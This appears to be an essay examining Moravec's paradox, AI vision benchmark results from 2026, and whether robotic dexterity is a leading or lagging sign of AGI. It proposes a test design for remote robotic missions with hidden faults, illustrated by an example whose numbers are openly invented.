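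If Moravec was right, how easy a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much ability a machine needs to do it, so picking up a loose stone could be a better test than a difficult exam. But his paradox also weakens the argument that a robot matching human control would be evidence of AGI. If a machine can excel at handling objects and still fail at abstract reasoning, its skill with objects is weak evidence that it can reason.

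In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox, that it cannot predict which problems will be hard for AI, and that it mostly reflects what researchers choose to work on. Those choices could create the pattern by themselves. Researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and may avoid those that are hopeless for both, which leaves the tasks where people and machines differ.

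Some researchers go further than Moravec and argue that intelligence needs a body, which would mean that general intelligence has to develop in robots. In the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks and others at MIT built robots starting with basic perception and movement, and gave abstract reasoning much lower priority. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence, because a system that acts on the world can pursue goals and learn from what happens.

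Morris and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that some cognitive tasks may require knowledge that comes from having a body, but they think AGI should be defined by what a system can do, however it learned to do it. AI systems' recent successes in mathematics also count against the claim that all advanced reasoning needs a body. A defender of the claim could reply that these systems learned from the writing of people who had bodies, but if so, a machine can get much of the benefit of having a body from text.

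### Famous proofs and clumsy hands

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a computer-checked proof of a more general version and progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

Robots did not make a similar leap. TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026) reports from a robotics conference in Boston that humanoid robots could do both, and fold laundry, but were still far from doing many different jobs on command. The best robot models succeed at 60 to 80 percent of new household tasks.

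Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they had only an 86 percent chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 percent and miscounting for 23 percent. Pictures appeared in 58 percent of the questions, but the models still gave at least twice as many wrong answers per picture question as per text question. An AI model assigned the causes, and a second one attributed 72 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception.

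Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points on vision. This may be because a model that misreads a picture is reasoning from the wrong facts, even if it reasons carefully.

Other tests have found similar problems. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 percent of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferring something the picture did not show directly. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16 percent of basic vision questions, including 62 percent of the counting questions.

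*Humanity's First Exam* also provides some of the evidence that Narayanan found missing. Across 19 types of question, people tended to do worse where models did better (a correlation of −0.64). People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. But the paper kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, which is the kind of selection Narayanan warns about.

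The test does not show that people see better than the best models overall. A person working alone, without tools, answered 91 percent of the final questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked people to answer the same question repeatedly. The test used still pictures and written answers, whereas a robot can move its camera and look again, and must also judge weight and grip.

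### Is robotics a leading or a lagging sign?

Robots matching human control would be an early sign of AGI if robots had to become good before AI could become general, and a late sign if they caught up only afterwards. If their progress depended mainly on better hands, batteries and training data, it might have little to do with AGI.

If AGI means cognitive ability, the events of 2026 best fit the view that robot performance is a lagging sign of it. A system could score 100 percent on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues and still drop cups when controlling a robot, so clumsy robots are weak evidence that AGI is far away. If the definition includes physical work, robotics cannot lag behind AGI, because AGI would require robots that can do that work, though robotics may be the last part to arrive.

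Robotics depends partly on other AI. Robot models such as π0.7 build on networks trained on images and text, so better general models should improve robots too, although they cannot fix hardware limits such as a weak gripper.

Even after the famous proofs, robots would provide new evidence of general ability if they became good at recovering from faults that nobody had prepared them for. A proof checker establishes with certainty whether each step is valid, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. A robot, by contrast, has to determine for itself whether an action succeeded, sometimes with a faulty sensor, and it may not get a second chance.

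### Designing a fairer test

A better test would start with missions that the developers have never seen. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test material and an independent check of the tasks and results. For robots, this means the developers must finish their software before an outside team chooses the sites and jobs. The missions should also differ in kind, because missions in ten different deserts would mostly test whether a robot can explore deserts.

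The organisers would then hide faults in each mission, such as a jammed joint, a wrong map, or a sensor that drifts slowly enough to look normal. Both sides would know that something could go wrong but not what. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends testing recovery, uncertainty, safety and transfer to new situations as well as final success.

People and software would use the same robot, with the same cameras, maps, manuals and practice time. The main comparison should be with experts controlling the robot live, because beginners are too easy to beat and a team working with a communication delay is at a disadvantage. A team with the delay could take part separately to show how much of any performance gap comes from waiting.

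People's preparation must count too. An engineer who marks every target before the robot starts has done part of the robot's job, and the autonomy ratio leaves out that work if it covers only the mission itself. Education and general training need not count for either side, but work on a particular mission should count from the moment the organisers reveal it.

The score should be the number of valid results. Wang and colleagues ask for evidence that new observations changed a system's choices, and for a record of what people contributed. Judges who do not know which side produced a result should decide whether the evidence supports it. Richter and colleagues found that measuring precision outdoors requires reliable correct answers for comparison, which are not always available. The organisers could provide these answers by burying samples of known composition and surveying the site beforehand.

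Finally, the robot should have to succeed repeatedly. The Metaculus question accepts a single demonstration, so a robot that succeeds 20 percent of the time would have an 89 percent chance of passing within ten tries. If it had to succeed in four out of four tries, its chance would be 0.16 percent.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the organisers run one mission that everyone has rehearsed and three that nobody has seen. Each lasts 40 hours and offers 25 possible valid results, such as the correct origin of a rock layer or the location of a leak. There are four hidden faults in each unseen mission. Before the test, the organisers decide that software matches people if it gets at least 90 percent of the live operators' score on every unseen mission. All the numbers below are invented:

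| | Live operators | Delayed team | Software A | Software B | Software C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed desert survey | 20 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Unseen lava cave | 18 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| Unseen seabed survey | 16 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 15 |
| Unseen satellite repair | 15 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Total for unseen missions | 49 | 17 | 13 | 48 | 46 |
| Hidden faults overcome (of 12) | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
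| Hours of human preparation per unseen mission | 40 | 40 | 40 | 600 | 40 |

Software A is probably a good specialist. It matches human control on two missions, beating the live operators in the desert and tying with the delayed team in the cave. But it gets only 27 percent of the operators' total on the unseen missions and overcomes only one fault.

Software B has the best record of the three programs on unseen missions, but its engineers spent 15 times as long preparing for each mission as the operators did. Such preparation would be useful on a real expedition if the engineers had time for it. But the record mostly reflects the engineers' ability, so it is weak evidence that the software is general.

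Software C scores slightly lower than B but reaches 93 or 94 percent of the operators' score on every unseen mission, with no extra preparation. It also overcomes almost as many faults as the operators do. This is the result that would indicate general ability in remote physical work.

The rule applies to each mission because a total can hide a serious weakness. A program that scored 25, 20 and 4 would match the operators' total of 49 but could barely repair anything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly describes general intelligence as adequate ability across many areas, where a severe weakness in one can cause serious problems overall.

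Three missions would still be too few. A program that matches people on only half of all such missions would have a 12.5 percent chance of passing three in a row and a 0.1 percent chance of passing ten. The organisers would need new missions each time, because a fault is no longer hidden once developers have read about it.

Low scores could have several causes. If the operators and the software each managed two satellite repairs, the gripper might be too clumsy for anyone, and the tie would be almost no evidence either way. If the operators managed 15 and the software 2, the organisers could let the software choose each action while a person moved the arm. A rise to 14 would show that the software had chosen the right actions but carried them out badly. The organisers could also run the software on a faster computer to see whether a slow processor had limited its score.

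Even software C could fall short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because none of these missions tests knowledge of history, written argument or several of the other abilities they include. One of their ten abilities is storing new long-term memories, for which GPT-5 scored zero. A single visit to each site would not test this properly. The organisers could test it by sending software C back to the cave a month later, without letting engineers update it, and checking whether it remembered which slope was loose and how it had freed the jammed joint.
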